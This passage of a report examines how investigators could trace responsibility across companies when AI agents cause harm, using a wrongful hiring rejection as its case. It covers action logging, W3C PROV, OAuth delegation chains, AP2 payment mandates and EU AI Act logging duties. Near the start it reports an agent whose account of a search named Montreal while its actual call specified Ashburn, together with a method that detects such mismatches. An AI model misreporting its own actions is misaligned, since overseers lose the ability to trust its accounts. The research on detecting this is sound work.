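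To check at least the actions, they place a small program between the agent and each local tool server to record every message. Two more programs record shell commands and changes to files, and a final program compares these records with the agent's account. In their example, an agent reported a search in Montreal when its call had specified Ashburn. The comparison can expose a false account of an action, but it can't detect when the agent gives a false reason for something it did. Vispute and Kadam have tried their form on one company's agent for diagnosing system failures, but they have only planned their full evaluation.

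They also propose replaying an investigation with the recorded tool answers and a different model or prompt. The screening company could then rerun the ranking without the conviction and without contacting the records company again.

### Whose logs would fill the gap

The gap between the conviction and the ranking lies entirely inside the screening company, so the company could use its own logs to narrow it without help from the other three. But the investigator would need the full logs as well as the spans. IBM's gateway, for example, exports the names of tools but not their arguments, which Wu and colleagues' method requires. If the records company also used a model, perhaps to choose among several court cases, there would be a second gap, and the investigator would need that company's full logs too. A shared trace-id would help both companies find the right log entries, but it could not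 show which entries the models had relied on.

None of the three papers reports a test across organizations. Wong and Chen leave the case of agents on different companies' machines to future work, and Vispute and Kadam leave investigations by several agents. Their recording programs protect the logs from the agent but not from the company that runs it.

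## Recording who acted for whom with the W3C PROV model

A trace tree shows which operation called which, but not who was responsible for an operation or on whose authority it ran. W3C, which standardized the `traceparent` header, also has a standard for recording responsibility and authority. It is called PROV, short for provenance, and became a W3C Recommendation in April 2013. PROV can describe anything from data files to paintings, so companies can apply it to AI systems without changing its basic terms.

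### Three types and six relations

Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, the document that defines the model, divide the contents of a provenance record into three types:

- An entity is a thing, such as the applicant's file, the ranking or the rejection message.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as the criminal-records search.
- An agent is anyone or anything that "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does.

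The third type, agent, includes people, organizations and running software, so the employer and its hiring agent both count. Below, "PROV agent" means an agent in this wider sense.

Six relations connect the three types:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used(activity, entity)` | The activity began to use the entity |
| `wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity)` | The activity finished producing the entity |
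| `wasDerivedFrom(entity2, entity1)` | Entity 2 is a transformed or updated version of entity 1, or someone built it from entity 1 |
| `wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent)` | The PROV agent had a role in the activity |
| `wasAttributedTo(entity, agent)` | The PROV agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(agent2, agent1, activity)` | PROV agent 2 carried out the activity for PROV agent 1, which keeps some responsibility |

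In PROV, "responsibility" means less than it does in law. An email by Klyne from November 2011 records the working group's proposal to define agents by their responsibility and to keep words like "causing" out of the definition. The group did not want to count input data as an agent just because it can affect a result. The wrong conviction is therefore an entity, however much it affected the ranking. Missier (2012) warned that a draft used "responsibility" both for having a role in an activity and for answering for a subordinate, and the final text still does. Its examples of association include sitting in the audience of a panel discussion, so an investigator should not treat `wasAssociatedWith` as a finding of fault.

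### The rejection as a PROV graph

With access to all four companies' records, an investigator could describe the applicant's rejection in PROV-N, a notation meant for human readers. This version leaves out the lines that declare each entity, activity and PROV agent:

```
// What came from what
wasGeneratedBy(courtRecord, lookup)
used(search, courtRecord)
wasGeneratedBy(searchResult, search)
wasDerivedFrom(searchResult, courtRecord)
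used(rank, searchResult)
used(rank, applicantFile)
wasGeneratedBy(ranking, rank)
wasDerivedFrom(ranking, searchResult)
used(reject, ranking)
wasGeneratedBy(rejection, reject)
wasDerivedFrom(rejection, ranking)

// Who had a role
wasAssociatedWith(lookup, courtDataService)
wasAssociatedWith(search, toolServer)
wasAssociatedWith(rank, screeningAI)
wasAssociatedWith(reject, hiringAgent)
wasAttributedTo(ranking, screeningCompany)

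// Who acted for whom
actedOnBehalfOf(toolServer, recordsCompany, search)
actedOnBehalfOf(recordsCompany, screeningCompany, search)
actedOnBehalfOf(screeningAI, screeningCompany, rank)
actedOnBehalfOf(screeningCompany, employer, rank)
actedOnBehalfOf(hiringAgent, employer, reject)
```

Starting from the rejection, the investigator finds that the hiring agent sent it for the employer. The rejection came from a ranking, which the screening AI produced for the screening company, which was also working for the employer. Some questions are easy to answer from this graph, and others are impossible:

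| Question | Answer from the graph |
|---|---|
| What was behind the rejection? | The ranking, the search result and the court record |
| Which system sent it, and for whom? | The hiring agent, for the employer |
| Which other decisions used the same court record? | Any that appear in a graph with the same identifier for that record |
| Did the employer authorize a criminal-records search? | Unknown, because its delegation covers only the ranking |
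| Does the conviction belong to the applicant? | Unknown |
| Would the applicant have got the job without it? | Unknown |
| Who should compensate the applicant? | Several candidates, with no shares |

The investigator could partly answer the question about authorization by adding a plan to the record. In PROV, a plan is an entity that sets out the steps a PROV agent intends to follow, and `wasAssociatedWith` can optionally include one. If the employer's written instructions were recorded as the plan for the ranking, a reader could check whether they mentioned criminal records.

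Whoever writes the graph has to make several judgements. This graph has no line recording that the court-data service acted for the records company, because the service may just sell data to anyone with an access key. Moreau and Missier define delegation broadly enough that another writer could add the line. The records company would then keep some responsibility for the lookup.

The `wasDerivedFrom` lines also require judgement, because an activity may use one entity and produce another without the second coming from the first. In Moreau and Missier's example, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. They don't specify how to decide whether a derivation exists. The screening company would need to know what its model relied on before writing that the ranking came from the search result, and its logs may not contain that information.

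### When two companies describe the same event

In practice, no investigator would start with everyone's records. Each company would write its own part of the graph, and each line would be only that company's claim. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for writing such records, two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing and both statements will be valid PROV. Software can reject impossible graphs, such as one in which an activity uses an entity before that entity exists, but it cannot reject a false record that is plausible.

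PROV's partial remedy is the bundle, a named set of statements that is itself an entity. Because it is an entity, it can have its own provenance, such as who wrote it and when. Suppose the records company and the screening company disagree about what the search returned:

```
bundle rec:account
  entity(rec:answer1907, [ rec:match="name and birth date only" ])
  wasGeneratedBy(rec:answer1907, rec:query1907)
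endBundle

bundle scr:account
  entity(scr:result5530, [ scr:status="confirmed conviction" ])
  used(scr:ranking812, scr:result5530)
endBundle

entity(rec:account, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(rec:account, rec:company)
entity(scr:account, [ prov:type='prov:Bundle' ])
wasAttributedTo(scr:account, scr:company)
```

The record keeps both accounts and identifies the company each is attributed to. In a dispute, the applicant can see that the records company described a weak match and the screening company treated it as certain. But PROV-DM doesn't include signatures, so anyone could write a bundle and attribute it to the records company. The companies would have to sign their bundles and keep them in tamper-evident storage.

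Software also won't link the two companies' accounts automatically. The prefixes `rec:` and `scr:` show which company issued each identifier, which keeps unrelated records apart when both companies choose the same number. But software will also treat `rec:answer1907` and `scr:result5530` as different things, because in PROV two entities are equal only if they have the same identifier. An investigator who knows they are the same answer can add `alternateOf(rec:answer1907, scr:result5530)`, which states that both present aspects of one thing. PROV has no such relation for activities, so the two companies' names for the same search would stay unlinked.

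PROV gives companies a common vocabulary, but they still need shared identifiers to connect their records. In an example from Moreau and Missier, Bob records the creation of a report, and Alice records that a second report came from the first. A third party merges their bundles into a new one and notes that it came from both. The merged graph is connected because Alice used Bob's identifier for the first report. In the hiring example, the records company could return its identifier with the search result, and the screening company could use that identifier in its own account.

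### PROV-AGENT

PROV-DM has a type for running software, but nothing specifically for prompts or language models. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, added these. The team works at two US national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne, where AI agents increasingly help to run experiments. Its model builds on PROV and takes terms from MCP:

| PROV-AGENT class | PROV type | What it records |
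|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | An AI agent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of a tool |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| Prompt and ResponseData | Entity | What went into the model and what came out |
| DomainData | Entity | The data that the work is about, such as sensor readings |

If a tool relies on a model's answer, the PROV relation `wasInformedBy` connects the two. It means that one activity used something another produced. Because ordinary computing tasks are in the same graph, a user can trace an error from a sensor through a model's answer to later results.

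The team captured these records with Flowcept, its open-source tracking system. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A second piece of software wraps the connection to the language model and saves each prompt and response. Flowcept collects all of this data in a central database.

#### The test at Oak Ridge

The test case was a metal 3D printer that builds parts layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of different choices for the next layers. Another program scores the options. An AI agent then sends the scores to GPT-4o in the cloud and chooses an option. Each choice affects the next, so one bad answer could spoil the rest of the part.

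Souza and colleagues showed how users could run five kinds of query, including tracing a decision back to the first sensor data or forward to the last layer, and looking up the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the real one. They call the evaluation preliminary and report no measurements of completeness or cost.

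The queries also start after someone has noticed a problem. The graph narrows the search, but a person still has to judge which input was wrong. To answer a query for "the reasoning behind the decision", the system retrieves the model's response, the kind of self-report that Wang and colleagues consider the weakest evidence.

The test covered equipment at the printer, a supercomputer and a cloud service, but it did not require matching records from different organizations. The printer and the supercomputer both belong to Oak Ridge, and one team installed the tracking software at both. The cloud model belonged to another company, but that company contributed no records. Flowcept recorded only what the laboratory sent to the model and received from it.

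A company would have trouble repeating this with tools run by another organization, because Flowcept's extra line goes into the tool's own code. Oak Ridge could edit that code since it ran the tools itself, but the screening company can't edit the records company's tool server. The screening company could record its own side of the call, but the records company would have to install compatible software to record the other side and agree to share the results.

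### Delegation with a signature

An `actedOnBehalfOf` line is easy to write, even if it is false. Other systems produce evidence of delegation that the receiving company can check before it acts, but they cover much less than PROV does.

#### Nested actors in access tokens

Many online services use OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to another on a user's behalf. The service presents an access token, a piece of data issued by an authorization server. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from January 2020, a service that receives a token can exchange it for a new one to use with the next service. The new token can contain an `act` field that names the party now acting, with earlier parties nested inside it. If the four hiring companies used this method, the court-data service might receive:

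```
{
  "aud": "https://courtdata.example",
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "manager@employer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://records.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://screening.example",
      "act": { "sub": "https://agent.employer.example" }
    }
  }
}
```

The records company is calling the court-data service on behalf of the employer's hiring manager. The employer's hiring agent acted first, followed by the screening company and then the records company. If the token is signed, the court-data service can verify that the authorization server at `login.example` issued this chain, but it must still trust that server to have listed everyone. If a service requests a token using only the user's token, without one that identifies the service itself, the result is impersonation instead of delegation, and the new token does not show that the service is acting for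 the user.

The standard also requires a company deciding whether to grant access to consider only the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as "informational only". The court-data service could therefore keep the chain as a record, but could not refuse a search because it distrusted the screening company. Like `tracestate`, the chain would also reveal the records company's customers to its supplier.

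Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that nested actors give no cryptographic proof of the path a request actually took. They proposed a tamper-evident list in February, and by June Prasad and colleagues had expanded it into six variants. Some of these disclose only part of the chain, which could ease the records company's concern. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, found that OAuth's specifications also lack a consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a user across organizations. All of these proposals are drafts, and IETF drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed.

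#### Signed mandates for payments

A token of this kind shows who is acting, but only roughly what the user wanted. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, records the user's limits in detail. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of gold sneakers for $199. If the user is away when the agent buys them, the purchase works like this:

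1. The user approves limits, such as the acceptable shoe and shop, on a screen that no AI controls. This produces signed "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key. The sample checkout mandate expires after an hour.
2. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase. They contain a hash of the checkout and are tied to the open mandates by another hash.
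4. The shop checks the purchase against the limits on items and shops. The company that supplies the payment details checks it against the limits on payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it answers.

The hash of the checkout links the shop's records of the items to the payment companies' records of the payment, because both contain it. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash and confirm that the records describe the same purchase. The payment companies do not need to see the items. To stop them from guessing a likely order and comparing hashes, AP2 requires the shop to use a type of signature that comes out differently each time.

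These mandates are much better evidence than a PROV statement, but the user doesn't always sign them. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead, and the sample open mandate carries the label `agent-provider-key-1`. A mandate signed by the provider proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. The mandates also can't show that the agent chose sensibly within its limits.

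The current AP2 specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, rules for settling disputes, or how long companies must keep the evidence. In the hiring example, one company's AI passes work to another's, so even a version of AP2 for background checks would need an extension to cover it. With that extension, the employer's signed limits could serve as the plan in the PROV graph, and the investigator would no longer have to rely on the screening company's account of them.

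Payment companies do not yet routinely share this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what a consumer had authorized an agent to do. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

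### Can responsibility be computed?

PROV lists the parties that bear some responsibility, but Moreau and Missier deliberately leave out "to what degree" each is responsible. To fill this gap, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that responsibility for harm by AI agents can be computed if companies record provenance throughout a system's life, and that no other basis is viable.

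Their calculation starts with each party's causal contribution. Let *ω* be the harm, *τ* what actually happened, and *τ*₋ₚ the same events with party *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralized. The contribution is the difference that *p* made to the probability of harm:

*κ*(*p*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ]

A party's share of responsibility, *ρ*(*p*), has to meet three conditions:

1. It is proportional to *κ*(*p*) if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise.
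2. All the parties' shares, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators and standards bodies, add up to 1.
3. No party that made a real and foreseeable contribution has a share of zero.

Suppose the applicant's chance of rejection was 90%. It would have been 20% if the records company had also compared addresses, and 55% if the screening company had required a person to check any conviction. Suppose also that both companies could have foreseen the error. Their contributions are then 0.70 and 0.35, a ratio of two to one.

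However, the conditions do not determine the shares. The records company could bear 60%, the screening company 30% and institutions 10%, but shares of 20%, 10% and 70% would fit equally well, because the remainder can be any size. Hu and colleagues say that adding up to 1 makes the proportions precise, but the total is always 1 when the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. A court setting compensation would still need another rule.

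They also score each party on several dimensions, such as law, ethics and professional standards, and combine the scores using weights that people choose for each setting. This is hard to reconcile with the first condition, because if new weights change the two-to-one ratio, the shares no longer follow the causal contributions, and otherwise the weights have no effect on how the two companies divide the blame.

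Removing one party at a time can also leave no one responsible. Suppose the screening company had bought the same wrong conviction from two records companies, and either report was enough for a rejection. If either records company were removed, the applicant would still have lost the job because of the other. Both contributions are zero, so neither company bears any share of the responsibility.

The probabilities would be hard to obtain in any case. An investigator would have to rerun several companies' systems and decide what "neutralized" means for each. For example, the investigator could remove the records company's mistake either by comparing addresses or by not searching at all, and the two could give different results. Hu and colleagues accept that *κ* is a "theoretical anchor" that no one observes directly.

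#### What the experiments measured

Hu and colleagues trained monitoring programs to estimate, from an agent's actions so far, whether it was about to fail. On four sets of test tasks, including web navigation and customer service, the programs did much better than both chance and a language model without special training. Such warnings could help an operator stop an agent before it fails.

But predicting failure is different from measuring who contributed to it. On the web tasks, one warning sign was an explicit error message, which usually came about four-fifths of the way through a run and could easily be a symptom of a failure that had already happened. The experiments did not remove any company's decisions and compare the results, so they did not estimate *κ* for anyone.

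The paper's worked example uses two other warning signs from the web tasks. It attributes a badly chosen search query to the developer of the agent's skill, who set no limits on searches, and a detour to Google to the platform's operator, who did not restrict navigation. These attributions are plausible, but they are the researchers' judgements. The monitor produced only risk scores of 0.510 and 0.434 and did not identify either party.

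Hu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that keeping such records is expensive and favours large companies. They reply that lack of trust is what holds adoption back. That may be true, but it does not help a small records company that has to pay for records that mainly protect other people. The second objection is that companies with different interests and values will never agree on the weights. Hu and colleagues reply more convincingly that written weights at least let others see and challenge the disagreement.

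Hu and colleagues also propose keeping, from the start, a list of which party developed, deployed or maintained each component. This list needs no probabilities. Even if the companies recorded nothing else, the applicant would know which of them to ask about the conviction.

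## Whether logs kept under the EU AI Act can be joined

W3C's headers, MCP's trace fields and PROV let companies decide what to record, but the EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. If the employer in the hiring example is in the EU, at least one of the four companies will have to keep logs. A screening company based elsewhere has the same duties if its ranking is used in the EU.

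Most of the duties fall on two kinds of company. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. One company can be both. The text of the articles below comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

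### When the duties start

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the start date of the duties to depend on whether standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

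Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the EU market before the relevant date has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. The screening company could launch its AI in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties as long as it left the design unchanged. Replacing the underlying language model might well end the exemption.

The postponement covers Articles 12, 19, 21, 25 and 26. Article 73, on serious incidents, is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start on the same new dates.

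Even if the duties had already applied in July 2026, they would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act exempts most testing before a system goes on the market, and most of those agents ran on an internal research model.

### What companies must record and keep

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
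| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

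Article 12 requires the logs to help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. The logs must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market and the deployer's monitoring of it in use. For most systems, the article lets the provider decide which events and details to log for these purposes.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database. These systems must be able to record at least four things:

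- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who checked the result

A deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control.

A similar record of the criminal-records search would help in the applicant's case. It would name the database, show that the match was based on a name and a birth date, and show whether anyone had checked the match. But the rules don't require any of these fields here, because the screening company searched for text, not a face.

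### Which of the four companies must log

| Company | Probable role under the Act | Must it keep logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Deployer of the screening AI; deployer or provider of its hiring agent | Yes, those under its control |
| Screening company | Provider of the screening AI, and possibly its deployer | Yes |
| Records company | Supplier to the screening company | Not if its tool server only runs ordinary database searches |
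| Court-data service | Supplier to the records company | Probably not |

If the employer's staff or its hiring agent operates the screening AI through an account, the employer is a deployer. But the logs would probably be on the screening company's servers, so the employer would have few of its own to keep. If the screening company runs the AI itself and sells finished rankings, it is arguably the deployer as well as the provider.

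Under Article 25(1), a company that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of that system. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to select applicants could therefore also have to meet Article 12 itself. The assistant's original provider would have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which many providers may prefer to do in their terms.

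The records company probably has no logging duty, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a plain search by name and birth date is unlikely to qualify. If the company used a model to choose among several court cases, its tool server would be an AI system. The server might be a high-risk system if the company advertised it for screening job applicants, since promotional material helps determine a system's intended purpose.

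As a supplier, the records company still comes under Article 25(4), which covers tools and services used in a high-risk system. The screening company could use the required written agreement to demand that every search result carry a search number and that the records company keep its own log under the same number. The article doesn't require them to agree on this. It requires only what the provider needs to meet its own duties, none of which refers to a shared number. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, which could include a clause on identifiers.

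The court-data service has a contract with the records company but not with the screening company, so the chain of written agreements probably doesn't reach it. The Act would therefore secure logs from the two companies that received the wrong conviction, but probably not from the two that found and supplied it.

### Which fields could link two logs

The employer and the screening company could both comply with Article 12 without their logs sharing a join key. Rules for food and stock orders, by contrast, require companies to pass on or report identifiers.

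Spain's AI supervision agency has published more detailed advice. In a non-binding guide to record-keeping, AESIA (2025) lists the information that logs of AI systems most often contain. Three of the items could help to connect the screening company's log to the records company's:

| Suggested item | What the screening company might record | Would it lead to the right entry at the records company? |
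|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier of the record | Ranking 812 | No, because the records company never received this number |
| Source of the input data | The records company's name | Only to the right company |
| Relationships with other records | Based on search 5530 | Yes, if the records company also logged 5530 |

The third item would be enough to join logs from different companies, but the guide does not specify whether "other records" include another company's. A screening company could reasonably use the item only for links within its own log.

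One of AESIA's worked examples, a system that helps decide on promotions, is close to the hiring case. AESIA suggests recording the time of each action, the user who took it, the candidate's profile, the result of each assessment and the reasons for the decision. If the employer and the screening company both kept such records, an investigator could probably match them by the applicant's details and the time. That is risky, because a match by name and birth date attached someone else's conviction to the applicant. Matching by the employer's order number would be safer.

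### How long the logs last

The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days that Meta kept its traces. Companies must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator could therefore still read how the screening AI was meant to work years after the logs showing what it did with one applicant had probably been deleted.

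Suppose the employer rejects the applicant on 10 January 2028. If both companies keep their logs only for the minimum period, they may delete them from 10 July. An applicant who learns of the wrong conviction in August might find that the logs are already gone.

Joined records remain complete only until the first log an investigator needs is deleted. If the employer keeps its logs for two years and the screening company keeps its logs for six months, the employer's order number will no longer match any log entry at the screening company after six months. The records company could delete its search log after a week without breaching Article 19 or 26 if it is neither a provider nor a deployer.

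The same problem arises with the developer of the language model that the screening AI uses. If the screening company reaches the model through an API, the developer may keep a copy of the prompts and answers. Selling access to a general model does not in itself make the developer the provider of the screening AI, so the six-month minimum does not apply to that copy. If the developer deleted it after 30 days, an investigator would have only the screening company's account of what the model had received. The screening company could negotiate a longer retention period in its agreement under Article 25(4), and could also avoid depending on the developer by logging the full prompts and answers itself.

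### Who could demand both logs

None of these articles gives the applicant access to the logs. EU data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, but the applicant would first have to know which companies to ask.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, have the main powers. Article 21 entitles them to a provider's logs, so they could get the screening company's. Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance law to everyone the AI Act covers, including deployers, and an authority could probably use that law to get the employer's logs too. One authority could then compare the two sets of logs. It would have a much weaker claim to logs from the records company and the court-data service if neither counts as a provider or deployer.

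The Omnibus complicates this when the same company developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising providers of such systems, with some exceptions. It supervises the deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If the screening company had built its own model, the AI Office would request the screening company's logs and a national authority would request the employer's. The two would have to cooperate to join the logs, and the Act requires national authorities to assist the AI Office.

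In those cases, the new Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. An order within six months of the rejection could stop the screening company from deleting its logs on schedule.

If the screening company had built its AI on another firm's model, a national authority would normally be in charge. If that authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Authorities in different countries can also propose joint investigations, but only into categories of system that pose a serious risk in at least two member states, so a single wrong rejection would hardly justify a joint investigation.

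Without a common identifier, an official with access to both logs would still have to pair the entries by name and time. The authority must also treat what it obtains as confidential, so the applicant might never see the result.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 could bring the companies together sooner, because it requires a provider to report and investigate serious incidents. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Whether the applicant's rejection qualifies is debatable. Acting on someone else's conviction might breach the applicant's data protection rights, but companies could argue that a single mistaken match is an ordinary error.

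If the incident qualifies, the screening company must report it as soon as it has established that its AI caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is useful when someone else holds part of the evidence.

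An employer that identifies the incident must immediately tell the screening company and then the authorities. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the records company, which could correct the match, or its other customers, who may be about to reject the same person.

The provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help an investigator who wanted to rerun the ranking without the conviction. The rule does not cover the records company's database, so the entry that caused the error could change in the meantime.

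All these deadlines depend on someone noticing the mistake, and the employer saw only an applicant with a low rank.

### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into technical requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging by AI systems. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. Following such standards is voluntary, but once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

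*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that neither standard was final. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment in late May. The European standards body CEN plans to publish both in mid-2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. Any further delay would leave providers little time to adapt their systems.

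Much of the text is not public. The free preview of ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is of an earlier draft and stops partway through the clause on traceability. It leaves out the clauses on what to log and who may have access. The public part covers the needs of an investigator unevenly:

| What an investigator needs | What the public part of the draft provides |
|---|---|
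| An identifier for each event | Not among the listed components of a log entry; the "event or message code" gives only the type of event, such as an error |
| The origin of each entry | A source identifier for the component, system, user or outside observer that generated the entry |
| The time | A recommendation to timestamp entries, with accuracy suited to the type of event |
| References to other systems | Interacting AI systems as a possible source of log data, for example when one hands a decision to another |
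| Links between entries | A requirement to make events and entries traceable to one another, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible |

The last row comes closest to a duty to join records. It does not limit the linked entries to one company's log, but it doesn't explicitly include other companies' logs. The provider's own risk assessment would largely decide whether the condition applies. A screening company that listed "conviction belongs to another person" among its risks would have good reason to log the search number. One that had not thought of this risk might conclude no link was necessary.

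The draft's documentation rules may be more useful to an outsider. They require providers to describe how accurate their timestamps are, how their log data is structured, and how their system interfaces with other systems. With these documents from both companies, an investigator could work out which fields in the two logs correspond and how far apart the two clocks might be.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German testing and standards organization, summarizes the rest of that draft. Logs would include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Outsiders would need permission to access the logs and would have to guarantee that they would store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. The draft contains a sample data structure but does not require a fixed one, so two companies could both follow the standard and still record the same search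 under different names and in different formats.

prEN 18229-1 has a narrower idea of tracing. According to the preview in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct from a system's logs how that system was functioning. The account has to be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The screening AI could pass this test while ranking the applicant last, because it used the search result exactly as its makers intended.

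The same draft could do more to extend how long logs are kept. It ties the level of traceability to the possible harm. Where the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. The preview ends in the middle of the table listing these levels, so the other levels and their requirements are not public. It is also unclear whether a lost job would count as irreversible harm.

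### Was Article 12 ever meant for this?

Article 12 requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", in the singular. This fits the Act's origins in product safety law, under which each manufacturer answers for its own product. Companies must keep only the logs they control, and the definition in prEN 18229-1 also covers one system at a time. On this reading, it is unfair to fault the Act for not connecting four companies' logs, because its purpose was to make each high-risk system open to inspection.

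The wording also supports a broader reading. Article 12 requires logs that help with the monitoring described in Article 72, and that monitoring must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The screening AI interacts with the employer's hiring agent on every order, and its provider could hardly analyse that interaction without knowing which of the agent's requests led to which ranking. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with other systems. A standard could therefore reasonably require a high-risk system to record any identifier that arrives with a request and store it with the identifiers of the requests the system sends as a result.

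The narrower reading better describes what the Act now requires, since no article mentions a shared identifier and the public drafts do not clearly require one. But the broader reading shows that the standards bodies could add such a requirement without a change in the law. The requirement would add little work, because A2A already gives each task an identifier and MCP reserves a place for a trace-id.

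Such a standard would connect the employer's log to the screening company's. If the records company returned a search number, it would also identify the right entry at the records company. The standard could not require the records company to keep that entry. Article 72 refers to other AI systems, and an ordinary database is not one, so the last two steps back to the court record would still depend on contracts or other laws.

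## What food and drug tracing rules require at each handover

A US rule for higher-risk foods, such as leafy greens and soft cheese, requires each company to pass a lot code to the next company, which must record it. The rule is not yet enforced, but it shows how a law could require companies to link their records. Similar laws cover prescription medicines in the US and the EU. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't require companies' logs to share an identifier.

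### One step back, one step forward

Older US rules require many food companies to record who they got a food from and who they sent it to. This is often called "one step back, one step forward". If people fall ill after eating at a restaurant, investigators ask the restaurant who supplied the food, then ask that supplier the same question, and so on until they reach a farm. An investigator in the hiring example would work the same way with order numbers.

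The trail can become unclear inside a warehouse. A distributor may buy lettuce from three packers in a week and deliver it to 40 restaurants without recording which packer's lettuce went to which restaurant. Investigators then have to investigate all three packers, and if each bought from three farms, they have nine farms to check.

In section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) of 2011, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require better records for high-risk foods. The FDA issued the Food Traceability Rule in November 2022.

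### Events, data and lot codes

The rule's text, in eCFR's *Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022), lists the points at which a company must make a record. It calls them critical tracking events:

- harvesting
- cooling before packing
- packing a raw crop for the first time
- receiving fish on land from a fishing vessel
- shipping
- receiving
- transformation, such as cutting, mixing or repacking

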